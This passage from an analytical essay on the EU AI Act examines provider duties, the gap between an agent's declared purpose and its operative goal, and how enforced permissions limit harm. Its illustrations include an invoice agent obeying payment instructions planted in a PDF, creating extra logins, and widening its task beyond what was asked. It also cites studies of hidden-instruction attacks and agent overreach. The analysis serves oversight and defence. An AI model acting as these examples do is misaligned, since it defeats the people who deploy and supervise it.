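The wholesaler now has to assess a system that it did not build. The amended Article 25(2) requires the software company to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing the assistant's known limitations and failure modes, and giving the wholesaler technical access for testing. Under the amendments, the company can also be fined if it fails to cooperate.

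The first provider does not have these duties, however, if it has made clear that nobody may turn its AI system into a high-risk one. The 2024 text already contained a similar exemption, but it mentioned only handing over documentation. The 2026 version extends it to all cooperation. The software company in the example excluded hiring, so it owes the wholesaler nothing under this paragraph.

This seems fair to a small developer that never meant its product to be used in hiring. But it leaves the wholesaler responsible for a conformity assessment without the documents it would need, such as a record of how often the assistant invents details when summarising a CV. The wholesaler would be sensible not to use the assistant for hiring, which may be what lawmakers wanted. If it does so anyway, it will have the legal duties in place of the developer, while knowing much less about the system.

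The exemption states that the whole paragraph "shall not apply", but that paragraph also contains the rule that the first provider stops being the provider. Read literally, the exemption would take that protection away from a company that forbade high-risk uses. The rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, so lawmakers probably meant to remove only those.

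Article 25(4) may restore some of the help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model or tool for it to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The wholesaler could argue that the software company is such a supplier. The software company would reply that Article 25(2) releases it from cooperating, and that lawmakers can't have meant Article 25(4) to reimpose that duty. The planned guidelines will have to address this too.

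### Two opposite objections

Critics object that the European Commission's reading of intended purpose catches too many systems. Paragraph 12 of the draft covers providers that present a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting it or excluding high-risk uses. The Commission will treat the intended purpose of such a system as including those uses, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Smith (2026) writes in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that this overturns what some people assumed about general-purpose assistants. BSA, the software trade association, made a similar complaint, warning of a "capability test".

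Smith's title is accurate if one stresses "by default", because a provider can avoid the result by excluding high-risk uses clearly, concretely and in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's website shows a recruiter using the product to sort candidates. The paragraph therefore applies to general assistants whose providers want to sell to everyone and exclude nothing, but not to every general assistant. Those providers would face severe consequences, since they'd have to manage risks for uses ranging from school admissions to asylum claims.

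The Act gives the critics some support. Article 25 refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until someone else changes their purpose, so lawmakers evidently expected such systems to exist. On the Commission's reading they still can, provided that their makers exclude high-risk uses. But almost the same exclusion exempts a maker from the duty to cooperate with anyone who later converts the system. That duty would then rarely apply to general-purpose assistants, because a maker that excluded high-risk uses would be exempt and a maker that excluded nothing would already be the provider of a high-risk system.

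The opposite objection is that a narrow description keeps a capable agent out of the high-risk class. Nearly every provider will respond to paragraph 12 by writing careful exclusions, and an agent that could rank applicants well will then legally count as a document assistant. The European Commission partly accepts this in the draft. It explains in a footnote that software for selecting business tenders isn't high-risk merely because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a self-employed person. ACT, the small developers' association, wants the same principle stated more generally.

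But under the footnote, the software stays outside the class only if its use does not in fact select or evaluate the person instead of the tender. This condition depends on results, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that purpose is the only relevant determinant. If the final guidelines applied it to every Annex III use, an agent that regularly produced shortlists could fall into the high-risk class whatever its documented purpose. Providers would object that paragraph 78 requires them to classify a system before anyone has used it.

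Lawmakers have written a rule that combines purpose with results. The July 2026 amendments banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains the test for providers, which has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design or capabilities make that output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry doubts that contract terms alone would count as adequate safeguards.

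A comparable rule for hiring would depend on whether an assistant foreseeably ranks applicants when someone connects it to their files, and whether anything in the software prevents this. It would be harder to apply than the ban on images, because a ranking may be implicit in the order in which a summary lists applicants and so be less obvious than a forbidden image. Ranking applicants is also lawful once a provider meets the requirements, whereas almost nobody has a legitimate reason to produce the banned images.

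### Why models have separate rules

The developer of a general-purpose model usually can't state one intended purpose for it. The same model may run an invoice agent, a hiring agent and a character in a video game, and its developer may never hear of most of these products. If the law classified the model by its purpose, the model would be high-risk for every use at once, or for none if its developer excluded them all. This would be the most extreme form of the problem in paragraph 12. Some dangers also depend more on what a model can do than on how it is used. A model that can find and exploit security flaws is a concern whether its developer sells it for programming or for homework.

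Lawmakers therefore regulated general-purpose models separately. European Parliament Research describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them and reduce that risk. The 2024 text uses computing power as a rough indicator, presuming that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

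The duties on this track have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine model providers a year later. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The AI Office also supervises most agents whose provider developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others, so in Germany the Federal Network Agency would supervise the wholesaler with its ranking assistant.

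The Act's rules for models apply regardless of the purpose a company declares. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Act is enforceable against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament dispute this, arguing that the rules don't cover research, testing or development. One of them, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, also thinks the AI Office, with about 125 staff, is far too small for the task.

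Even a well-staffed office would learn only part of what it needs from examining a model. Testers who give the model suitable tools can find out whether it is able to rank people or exploit a security flaw, but not which folders the wholesaler has connected, what permissions the administrator has granted or what the agent has stored in its memory. The wholesaler has that information, but the high-risk rules don't require it to assess what its assistant could do with those files and permissions as long as the assistant's purpose remains outside Annex III.

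## The maker's purpose, the instruction and the goal the agent acts on

The wholesaler's document assistant might add a shortlist to its summaries of job applications, though neither the provider's intended purpose nor the recruiters' request calls for one. Concluding that the assistant had a goal of its own would be ambiguous, because "goal" could mean the provider's purpose, the recruiters' instruction, or whatever objective would have let an observer predict the shortlist. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about agents.

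### Three things called a goal

The provider sets the intended purpose. An instruction tells the agent what to do, in the system prompt or in a request during use. The operative goal is the objective that best predicts what the agent does, including when it departs from its instructions. People can look up purposes and instructions because they are written down, but an operative goal is a hypothesis about the agent's behaviour that has to be tested.

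Suppose the wholesaler also runs an invoice agent, similar to Payables Agent but with fewer approval steps. Its provider states that it drafts accurate purchase invoices. The accounts manager tells it to finish each day's invoices by five o'clock and to ask her about any vendor it can't identify. On most days the agent's conduct fits both the purpose and the instruction, but they can come apart:

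| What happens | How purpose, instruction and operative goal compare |
|---|---|
| The manager asks for a letter disputing a parking fine, and the agent writes it | The operative goal matches the instruction, which falls outside the purpose |
| The manager tells the agent to skip the vendor check for a friend's company, and it keeps checking | The operative goal matches the purpose but not the instruction |
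| Shortly before five, the agent books an unknown vendor's invoice under the most similar name on the list | The purpose and the instruction agree, but the operative goal seems to be an empty queue |
| The manager asks for a list of last year's parking fines, and the agent invents amounts where receipts are missing | All three differ: accurate invoices, a list of fines, a list without gaps |

Product law can deal with the letter about the parking fine because the manager decided to use the agent for something new, but nobody made such a decision in the case of the misbooked vendor.

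### How to test for an operative goal

The model may have confused two similar names, so getting the vendor wrong doesn't prove that the agent was trying to empty the queue. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed what he called the intentional stance, which lets people discuss such cases without first deciding whether a machine has a mind. He argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

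A tester can therefore treat possible goals as rival predictions. All of the explanations below predict the same draft for an ordinary invoice from a known vendor, so a thousand ordinary invoices wouldn't help the tester to choose between them. An invoice from an unknown vendor does help, if the tester sends it at two different times:

| Explanation | Prediction at 10:00 | Prediction at 16:55 |
|---|---|---|
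| The goal is accurate drafts | Asks the manager | Asks the manager |
| The goal is an empty queue at five | Asks the manager | Picks the closest name |
| The model confuses similar names | Picks the closest name | Picks the closest name |

The time of day might still be a proxy for something else, such as a longer queue. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, in which the experimenter changes the effects of the system's actions. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

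In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. It therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this. The mouse will switch sides if it was after the cheese, but not if it had a habit of turning right.

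The invoice agent's tester could do something similar by telling the agent that invoices with an open question no longer count as outstanding. If the agent was guessing vendors to empty the queue, it should start asking the manager. If it was confusing similar names, the new rule should make no difference.

A thermostat fails this test because it doesn't adapt when somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They take the same view of most systems trained by trial and error, whose behaviour is fixed once training ends. Agents built on language models are less clear. The model's parameters may be frozen too, but it receives a new description of its situation on every run and can respond to changes in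 that description.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. They choose an outcome, such as getting the cheese, and for each level of success a system could reach, they calculate the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This means they don't have to assume a perfect agent. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts the system's real choices, and measure how much better it predicts them than chance does.

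For a mouse that heads towards visible cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect.

In one experiment, enlarging the target area on a small simulated grid lowered the score for reaching it, even though the simulated agent was behaving optimally. When a goal is easy to reach, many kinds of behaviour succeed, so success is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. A narrower goal, reaching the nearest target squares, still predicted the agent's path well. The same reasoning applies to a purpose statement like "help with any office task". Nearly everything a document assistant does is consistent with that purpose, so a regulator learns very little from finding that the assistant's conduct fits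 it.

MacDermott and colleagues see little value in using the method to score a language model on its own text, because any perfectly consistent system gets the highest score if its supposed goal is to produce exactly the output it produces. Testers have to choose outcomes outside the model, such as the number of misbooked vendors, and they may miss a goal if they choose the wrong ones. The score also describes behaviour only under the conditions tested, and two goals that lead to the same behaviour there may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. So far the method has been practical only in small simulations, because testers have to run alternative behaviours in the agent's environment.

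Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that a goal has no natural level of detail. A mouse in a maze might be after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its path may fit all three. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

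This is a good argument against claiming to have found an agent's one true goal. It is a weaker argument against regulation, which needs only to distinguish between goals that lead to different harms. A regulator doesn't care whether the invoice agent's goal is an empty queue or an empty queue on working days, unless the difference affects who gets paid. But Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that agents respond to one another, and that calculations that account for these responses quickly become unmanageable. The wholesaler's agent deals with clerks and vendors who adjust to what it does, and a test mailbox won't reproduce all of their adjustments.

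### If language models have no stable goals

Language models may have no stable goals to find. A language model continues text, and a slight change to the prompt may change its output from the work of a careful clerk to that of a hurried one. If small changes of wording have such large effects, no single objective may predict the model's behaviour for long.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, start from a similar view of the technology and criticise regulators for attributing reasoning to a program that only predicts text. They conclude from this that an agent's purpose cannot become too wide by itself, because it is "strictly bound by the system prompt" and the agent's tools. When an agent reads personal data that it didn't need, they blame the developer for failing to restrict its access. This comes close to the claim that an agent's conduct follows its declared configuration, although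 they also call the AI Act's reliance on a static intended purpose a fundamental flaw.

Osmond and Jego are right about tools and access controls, but the system prompt works only as far as the model follows it. They make their claim about a "deterministic computing environment", but elsewhere in the paper they describe an agent's steps as non-deterministic and impossible for its developer to foresee, which would mean that a prompt cannot strictly determine them.

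If language models have no stable goals, a declaration can't have fixed an agent's goal, which is a problem for anyone who relies on declarations. A provider could still make the more modest claim that an agent with a given configuration will nearly always stay within certain bounds when its inputs resemble those in the tests. Test results can support this claim without any theory of goals. But the more sensitive a model is to wording, the less its test results show about how it will handle new emails.

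The idea of an operative goal is also still useful in a modest form, because the objective that best predicts an agent's behaviour doesn't have to be permanent. If "empty the queue" predicts what the invoice agent does for a single afternoon, the agent can still book several invoices wrongly in that time. If no objective predicts its behaviour better than chance, a tester should report that it has no identifiable goal. The wholesaler would then have an unreliable agent, which is a different problem from an agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal.

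### How far the AI Act separates purpose from objective

Recital 12 of the AI Act covers part of this distinction. It states that the "explicit or implicit objectives" in the Act's definition of an AI system "may be different from the intended purpose" in a specific context. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish explicit from implicit objectives. A developer encodes explicit objectives directly, for example as a cost function that the system should minimise. Implicit objectives are unstated, but people can deduce them from the system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions. They may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The Commission thus accepts that observers can infer an objective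 from behaviour, much as Dennett proposed.

The European Commission's guidelines treat a system's objectives as internal to it, and its intended purpose as external and including the setting in which people use it. In their example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, and the intended purpose of helping a particular department with certain tasks. Whether it fulfils that purpose also depends on factors outside its internal operation, such as the data it uses and how the company fits it into its workflow.

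In this example the objective and the purpose do not conflict, since the department needs accurate answers. The guidelines contain no case like the invoice agent's, in which pursuing an objective defeats the purpose. They also have no obvious category for the user's instruction. The accounts manager states her deadline openly, so it isn't an implicit objective, but it doesn't fit the Commission's description of an explicit one either, because the developer did not encode it.

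The European Commission does not specify when the interaction with the environment takes place. It could mean training by trial and error before release, or everyday use on the wholesaler's computers. The guidelines describe AI systems as having a building phase and a use phase, and say that some systems' behaviour changes during use. The reference could therefore cover objectives that form while an agent is running, but it is unclear whether the Commission had these in mind.

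These paragraphs also have limited legal effect. They help decide whether a product is an AI system, but they don't require a provider to compare the purpose with the objective the system pursues.

### Five routes to a new goal

Runtime goal emergence is the forming, replacing or widening of an agent's operative goal while it runs, although no human has changed its declared configuration. It can happen in at least five ways:

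| Route | Example | Effect on the operative goal |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal adopted as a means | The agent creates a second login so that it can keep working overnight | Adds a means; changes the goal only if the means becomes an end |
| Gap in the instruction filled from training | Nobody mentioned duplicate invoices, and the agent deletes them | Reveals an existing tendency |
| Drift over a long run | After 300 invoices, the agent stops checking tax numbers | Changes the goal, unless the agent has only lost information |
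| Goal taken from text the agent reads | A PDF contains a command to replace a vendor's bank details, and the agent obeys | Changes the goal for that run |
| Self-widened scope | The manager asks for one corrected address, and the agent goes on to reorganise the whole vendor list | Widens the goal |

Restarting the agent often shows whether its goal changed during the run or was only revealed then. If a fresh copy also deletes duplicates when it first meets them, the tendency was there before the run began. If a fresh copy checks tax numbers but the copy that has processed 300 invoices doesn't, something during the run caused the change. A provider can look for existing tendencies before release if it thinks of the right situations to test, but tests on fresh copies will miss a goal that forms only after hours of work.

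Subgoals are a normal part of planning, and the second login may be harmless. But subgoals are hard to distinguish from final goals by observation alone. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the outcome. If the invoice agent needs a valid login to finish its work, it will look like an agent whose goal is to keep a valid login. The tester could tell the two apart by giving the agent a session that never expires. If it keeps creating logins, it is no longer doing so to process the invoices.

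Before testers conclude that a drifting agent's goal has changed, they need to rule out that it has lost the instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run that text may no longer include the instruction to check tax numbers. The scaffold can fix this by repeating the instruction. If the agent still skips the check when the text includes the instruction, a changed goal becomes a better explanation.

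Whether the PDF changed the agent's goal depends on how detailed a description of the goal we use, as Rajcic and Søgaard would expect. If the goal was to draft invoices, replacing the bank details is a new goal. But if the agent has always obeyed any command it reads, whoever wrote it, one could also say that its goal stayed the same and the PDF exposed it. MacDermott and colleagues make the related point that an observer can fully assess the goal of an agent that receives instructions only by including the instruction in the goal. The wholesaler wants an agent that follows the manager's instructions, not just any instructions. A tester can check whether the agent does this by putting the same command first in a message from the manager and then in a vendor's PDF.

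It is similarly hard to tell whether an agent has widened its own scope. An agent that reorganises the vendor list may have started with the single address and then extended the job, or it may have read the request from the start as covering the whole list. The restart test helps here too. If fresh copies plan to reorganise the list as soon as they receive the request, they are interpreting it too broadly. If the agent forms that plan only after correcting the address and noticing other mistakes, it has widened the scope during the run.

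### "The domain of science fiction"

Some legal scholars rule out most of this by definition. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, "which only the human user possesses", from solution autonomy, which lets the agent decide how to achieve the user's goal. Subgoals are consistent with this distinction, and so is some alarming behaviour. Reed and colleagues accept that an agent might break free of constraints that hinder its goal, and cite a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

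The scheme is useful for deciding who should answer for the result. As a description of how agents behave, however, it assumes that only the user can have a goal, and regulators need to find out whether that is true. Under this assumption, the reorganised vendor list and the replaced bank details both have to count as unexpected solutions to the manager's problem, even though neither helps to solve it.

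Nannini and colleagues make their remark about science fiction while explaining what they mean by "full autonomy", the fifth level of an automation scale in an international standard. They distinguish that level from a system's ability to modify its own goals or domain of use.

The capability they dismiss is almost word for word what the international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) calls autonomy. It defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. It also defines an AI system as producing outputs for "human-defined objectives", and an AI agent as an automated entity that acts "to achieve its goals". Under these definitions, an agent that works all night towards a goal set by its user is automated but not autonomous.

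Other definitions of autonomy take the goal as given. *Autonomous systems*, from the German research institute bidt, notes that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several of them, including one from the US standards agency NIST in which human operators or other systems assign the goals. Recent scales of autonomy mostly measure something other than who sets or changes the goal. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs every task without oversight. An agent could reach the top of that scale with its goal unchanged, and the goal of an agent near the bottom could still drift.

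The science-fiction label is reasonable for the invoice and recruitment agents that Nannini and colleagues discuss if "modifying" means that an agent permanently adopts a new purpose and nobody can stop it. But an agent can also move into a new domain of use during a single run. The document assistant does this when it adds a shortlist to its summaries, because it goes from handling documents to evaluating candidates. Nannini and colleagues take milder changes of this kind seriously, calling them "runtime behavioral drift".

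The definition's final condition, "without external intervention, control or oversight", is also ambiguous. It could mean that people are unable to intervene, or only that nobody did. The wholesaler can switch off its document assistant at any time, so the assistant does not meet the condition in the first sense. If it is enough that nobody intervened, the assistant meets the condition whenever recruiters rely on its shortlist before anyone checks where the list came from.

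## Where the claim holds: bounded tasks with enforced limits

A regulator doesn't need to know which goal an agent acts on if the agent could do little damage whatever its goal. Relying on declarations is therefore most defensible for bounded tasks, which have a closed set of possible actions, a clear end and results that someone can check. Many companies already restrict their agents to such tasks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams had deliberately given up some capability to keep control. The share may have changed since 2025, and the sample came partly from the researchers' own networks.

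### Six conditions

A declaration predicts an agent's conduct well under six conditions. Most of them close or narrow at least one of the five routes to a new goal (subgoals, gaps in the instruction, drift, text that the agent reads, and self-widened scope):

| Condition | Example for an invoice agent | Effect on the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed set of actions | It can only read invoices, look up vendors, write drafts and pay | Narrows subgoals and self-widened scope, since the agent has no tool for creating a login or reorganising the vendor list |
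| Permissions enforced outside the model | The payment software refuses any payment above a cap | Closes none, but restricts what the agent can do with any goal |
| Short run | One invoice per run | Narrows drift |
| Memory that resets | Every run starts from the same state | Closes drift from one run to the next, and stops a goal that came from a document from outlasting the run |
| Trusted inputs | Invoices arrive through a portal for approved vendors | Narrows goals taken from text, though an approved vendor can still send a hostile PDF |
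| Results that people can check | A clerk compares each payment with the purchase order | Closes none, but exposes drift and badly filled gaps before they repeat |

Short runs also reduce ordinary errors. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the usual calculation, in which a run of n dependent steps succeeds with probability pⁿ if each step succeeds independently with probability p. At 99% per step, a run of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time, and a run of 300 steps about 5%. Real runs can be worse, because one error may cause others. An error also puts the agent in a situation its testers are less likely to have tried.

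Few agents fully meet the memory condition. Payables Agent, for example, draws on the customer's past invoices. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority wants providers to separate an agent's memory by user and by type of processing, and to delete it after fixed periods. It wants this to protect privacy, but memory that people can inspect and erase also makes drift easier to control.

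The condition of trusted inputs is harder for an invoice agent to meet, because it has to read documents from outsiders. The Spanish authority also recommends a "rule of 2", under which an agent working without human oversight should combine at most two of three features: untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and autonomous actions that affect people. An agent that reads strangers' emails, has access to vendors' bank details and makes payments by itself has all three. Its operator could comply by having a clerk approve each payment.

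None of the six conditions stops an agent from filling a gap in its instructions with a habit from training, but they make such habits easier to find before release. If every run is short, starts from the same state and uses the same few tools, a run in everyday use closely resembles a test run. Suppose a provider tests the agent on 3,000 invoices like those its customers receive and never sees a forbidden action. By a standard statistical rule, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate of forbidden actions is below about one in 1,000, without any theory of the agent's goals. If the agent's memory kept growing, the test results would apply only to the agent as it was on its first day.

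### An invoice agent with a spending cap

The following case is an illustration with invented figures. The furniture wholesaler has an agent whose stated purpose is to pay correct invoices from known vendors. The payment software accepts at most €2,000 per payment and 20 payments a day from the agent. Every two days a clerk reviews the payments and can suspend the agent. Between two reviews, the most it can lose through payments is:

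€2,000 × 20 × 2 = €80,000

This maximum is the same whether the agent's operative goal is to keep accurate books, empty the queue or follow instructions a thief wrote in a PDF, but it depends on the details of the controls. If the software's daily count restarts at midnight and the clerk reviews at noon, the agent can make 20 payments on Monday afternoon, 20 on Tuesday and 20 on Wednesday morning, which raises the maximum to €120,000. If a second copy of the agent has its own count, the maximum doubles. If the clerk notices nothing for a year, the caps allow losses of €14.6 million.

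Now suppose the IT department wants the agent to resolve failed payments by itself, so it gives the agent a terminal that can run any command and the login for the company's bank account. The agent can now bypass the payment software and its caps by going directly to the bank. It could lose as much as the bank lets the account holder transfer, which may be the whole balance. The purpose statement hasn't changed and still correctly describes what the wholesaler wants from the agent, so someone who read only that statement couldn't tell the two agents apart.

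Even in the original set-up, the €80,000 limit covered only payments. The agent sees vendors' prices and bank details, and could leak them by copying them into the reference line of a one-euro payment. It could also do damage by not paying suppliers, who would eventually stop delivering.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes "action overreach", such as phoning an airport without being asked, from "data overreach", such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. A spending cap can't prevent data overreach, because it involves no spending. Data overreach may also be more common. *OverAct* (2026) reports that when agents make more tool calls than the user's words authorise, they mostly retrieve extra information closely related to the request. Many users would welcome some of this information, so not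 every excess call is harmful, but a company that wants to prevent such calls needs separate limits on what the agent can read.

### Stated limits and enforced limits

The €80,000 maximum would stay the same if the purpose statement described a different task, but there would be no maximum if the caps were only written in the system prompt. Some of the apparent success of declared purpose is therefore due to enforced permissions.

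Nannini and colleagues make the same distinction in their advice on security. They write that an instruction in a prompt not to delete files is "not a security control". They recommend giving an agent that summarises emails an interface that only lets it read them, so that it can't send or delete anything, whatever instructions are in its prompt or come from an attacker. They also want the scaffold to issue credentials only for the action the agent is about to take, whereas the wholesaler's agent holds a permanent bank login.

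*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures how much enforcement reduces an AI agent's policy violations. The agent served simulated airline customers under a written policy that prohibited, for example, changes to the cheapest tickets. When the policy relied only on the model's own compliance, 66.3% of the agent's attempts to change a record violated it. The researchers then added a gate, ordinary software that checks each tool call against rules derived from the policy and blocks any call that breaks them. The violation rate fell to 2.6%. In a simulated shop, the gate reduced it from 30.8% to 6.9%.

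The 66.3% figure comes from a small model, so it is not typical of the best agents, and a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation lowers it to 36.8%. Violations fell sharply once software enforced the same written policy, and that drop is more informative than either figure. A larger model from another developer showed the same effect.

Written limits still have some effect on their own. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder in which one old file might contain the only copy of a company's passwords. In one comparison, the agent overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios when the prompt didn't spell out what it was allowed to touch, and in none when it did. This supports relying on declarations, but the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of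 the scenarios at random.

The scaffold made a larger difference. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a scaffold that asks before continuing, and in 27.7% in the more permissive Claude Code. *SNARE* (2026) found the opposite ranking, with OpenHands overstepping most, in 36% of runs on average. It searched for scenarios that provoke overstepping and also counted unrequested changes to files, so its percentages aren't comparable with those above. But the reversal suggests that a regulator shouldn't approve a scaffold as safe based on one set of tests.

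Gates can also block legitimate payments. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues hid instructions in the data the agent read, telling it to send money to an attacker. These attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. The agent completed 70.8% of its ordinary tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, though with only 16 tasks this difference could be chance. In one of those tasks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill itself. The gate blocked the payment because the attackers' account numbers also appeared only in documents. The wholesaler would face the same problem with a new vendor's first invoice.

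In 8 of 288 attack runs, the attack diverted the agent into paying someone already in the account's history, which the rules allowed. A gate can't prevent harm that its rules permit. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that its gate excludes every action the encoded policy forbids, but adds that this doesn't make the policy complete.

Sometimes the policy is complete but the agent lacks the facts to apply it. The wholesaler may forbid payments to suspended vendors while keeping the list of suspensions in a database the agent can't see. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), five models broke company policy in 90% to 98% of risky cases when such facts were missing. Payment software that checks the list would help, whereas repeating the rule in the prompt would still leave the agent without the facts it needs.

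### Whether permissions count as part of the declaration

Defenders of declarations can correctly reply that where permissions work, declarations work too, because the declared configuration by definition includes tools, permissions and limits. A provider that declares "at most €2,000 per payment and 20 payments a day, enforced by the payment software" has given a regulator the information needed to calculate the worst case.

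The declaration can be wrong. If a technician sets the cap to €20,000 by mistake and the documents still say €2,000, the maximum loss between reviews becomes €800,000, because it depends on the software and not on the documents. The declaration is therefore useful only if someone has checked it. An inspector can do this easily by ordering a payment of €2,001 and seeing whether the software refuses it, whereas no single test could show that an agent's operative goal is to pay correct invoices.

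The reply therefore works when a declaration describes enforced controls and an inspector can verify it. It doesn't apply to the AI Act's narrower concept of intended purpose, which leaves out the deployer's choices. In the example, the wholesaler is the deployer and both sets the caps and hands over the bank login, so the agent's intended purpose is the same whether it has the caps or the terminal.

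Purpose still matters for choosing the permissions. Setting the €2,000 limit requires knowing that the agent pays small suppliers, and an auditor needs to know the purpose to judge whether terminal access is excessive. Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers of general agent platforms restrict the purpose "contractually and technically", for example by excluding recruitment in both the contract and the software.

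But turning a written purpose into working limits takes care. Yu and colleagues had a language model convert the airline's policy into candidate rules, then had to repair or reject 37% of them for structural faults. One rule, a literal translation of a sensible policy, required the agent to identify the customer before taking any action. This blocked the two lookups the agent uses to identify customers, so no conversation could have started.

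### Measuring the risk of a bounded agent

Enforced caps set a maximum loss but don't show how often anything goes wrong. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) criticises the AI Act's product-based approach to general agents but thinks regulators can still measure the risk of bounded ones. He proposes treating risk as a property of the agent and its environment together. In one version, the evaluator estimates how far the agent falls short of an ideally aligned agent in the same setting. In the other, the evaluator lists constraints, such as using only permitted actions, and adds up the violations, weighting each by its probability.

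To apply the second version, a regulator also has to decide how serious each violation is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. With these weights, the formula is:

risk = Σ (severity of constraint i × probability that the agent violates it)

The probabilities below are again invented. The same invoice agent works in two environments, a portal for approved vendors and a mailbox to which anyone can write:

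| Constraint | Severity | Probability per invoice, vendor portal | Probability per invoice, open mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the correct amount | 0.25 | 1% | 1% |
| Check the vendor before paying | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Never pay a fraudster | 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Risk per invoice** | | **0.0055** | **0.0245** |

For the portal, the sum is 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.004 + 1 × 0.001 = 0.0055. With the open mailbox, it is more than four times as high, even though the model, instructions and purpose statement are the same, so an assessment of the agent alone would miss the difference.

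A sum of this kind can hide how serious each error is. A risk of 0.0055 could mean 55 payments to fraudsters in 10,000 invoices, or 220 slightly wrong amounts. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could have a good average. A regulator would therefore want to know the maximum loss as well as the expected risk.

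The two figures also rest on different evidence. The probabilities come from tests, so they hold only while the agent behaves as it did then, and a goal that forms during use can make them wrong. The €80,000 maximum does not depend on predicting how the agent will behave, provided the payment software and the clerk do their jobs. But the risk measure can cover data leaks, which the spending cap does not, if someone adds a constraint against them and can estimate their probability.

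Faroldi limits both versions of his measure to closed settings. The evaluator must either know the best conduct in advance or be able to estimate how often violations occur across all the agent's possible runs. An invoice agent with four tools that takes five steps can call them in 4⁵ = 1,024 different sequences. Amounts and vendors also vary, but testers can sample them from the wholesaler's records. An agent with a terminal can enter any command, including ones that run programs it wrote itself, so testers can learn little from a sample of past runs about what it may do next.

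The list of constraints also becomes unreliable in an open setting, because nobody writes a rule against an action they haven't imagined. An agent with a terminal can also change its environment. If it edits the vendor list or switches off a spam filter, probabilities measured before the change no longer apply.

### How reliably narrow agents keep to their task

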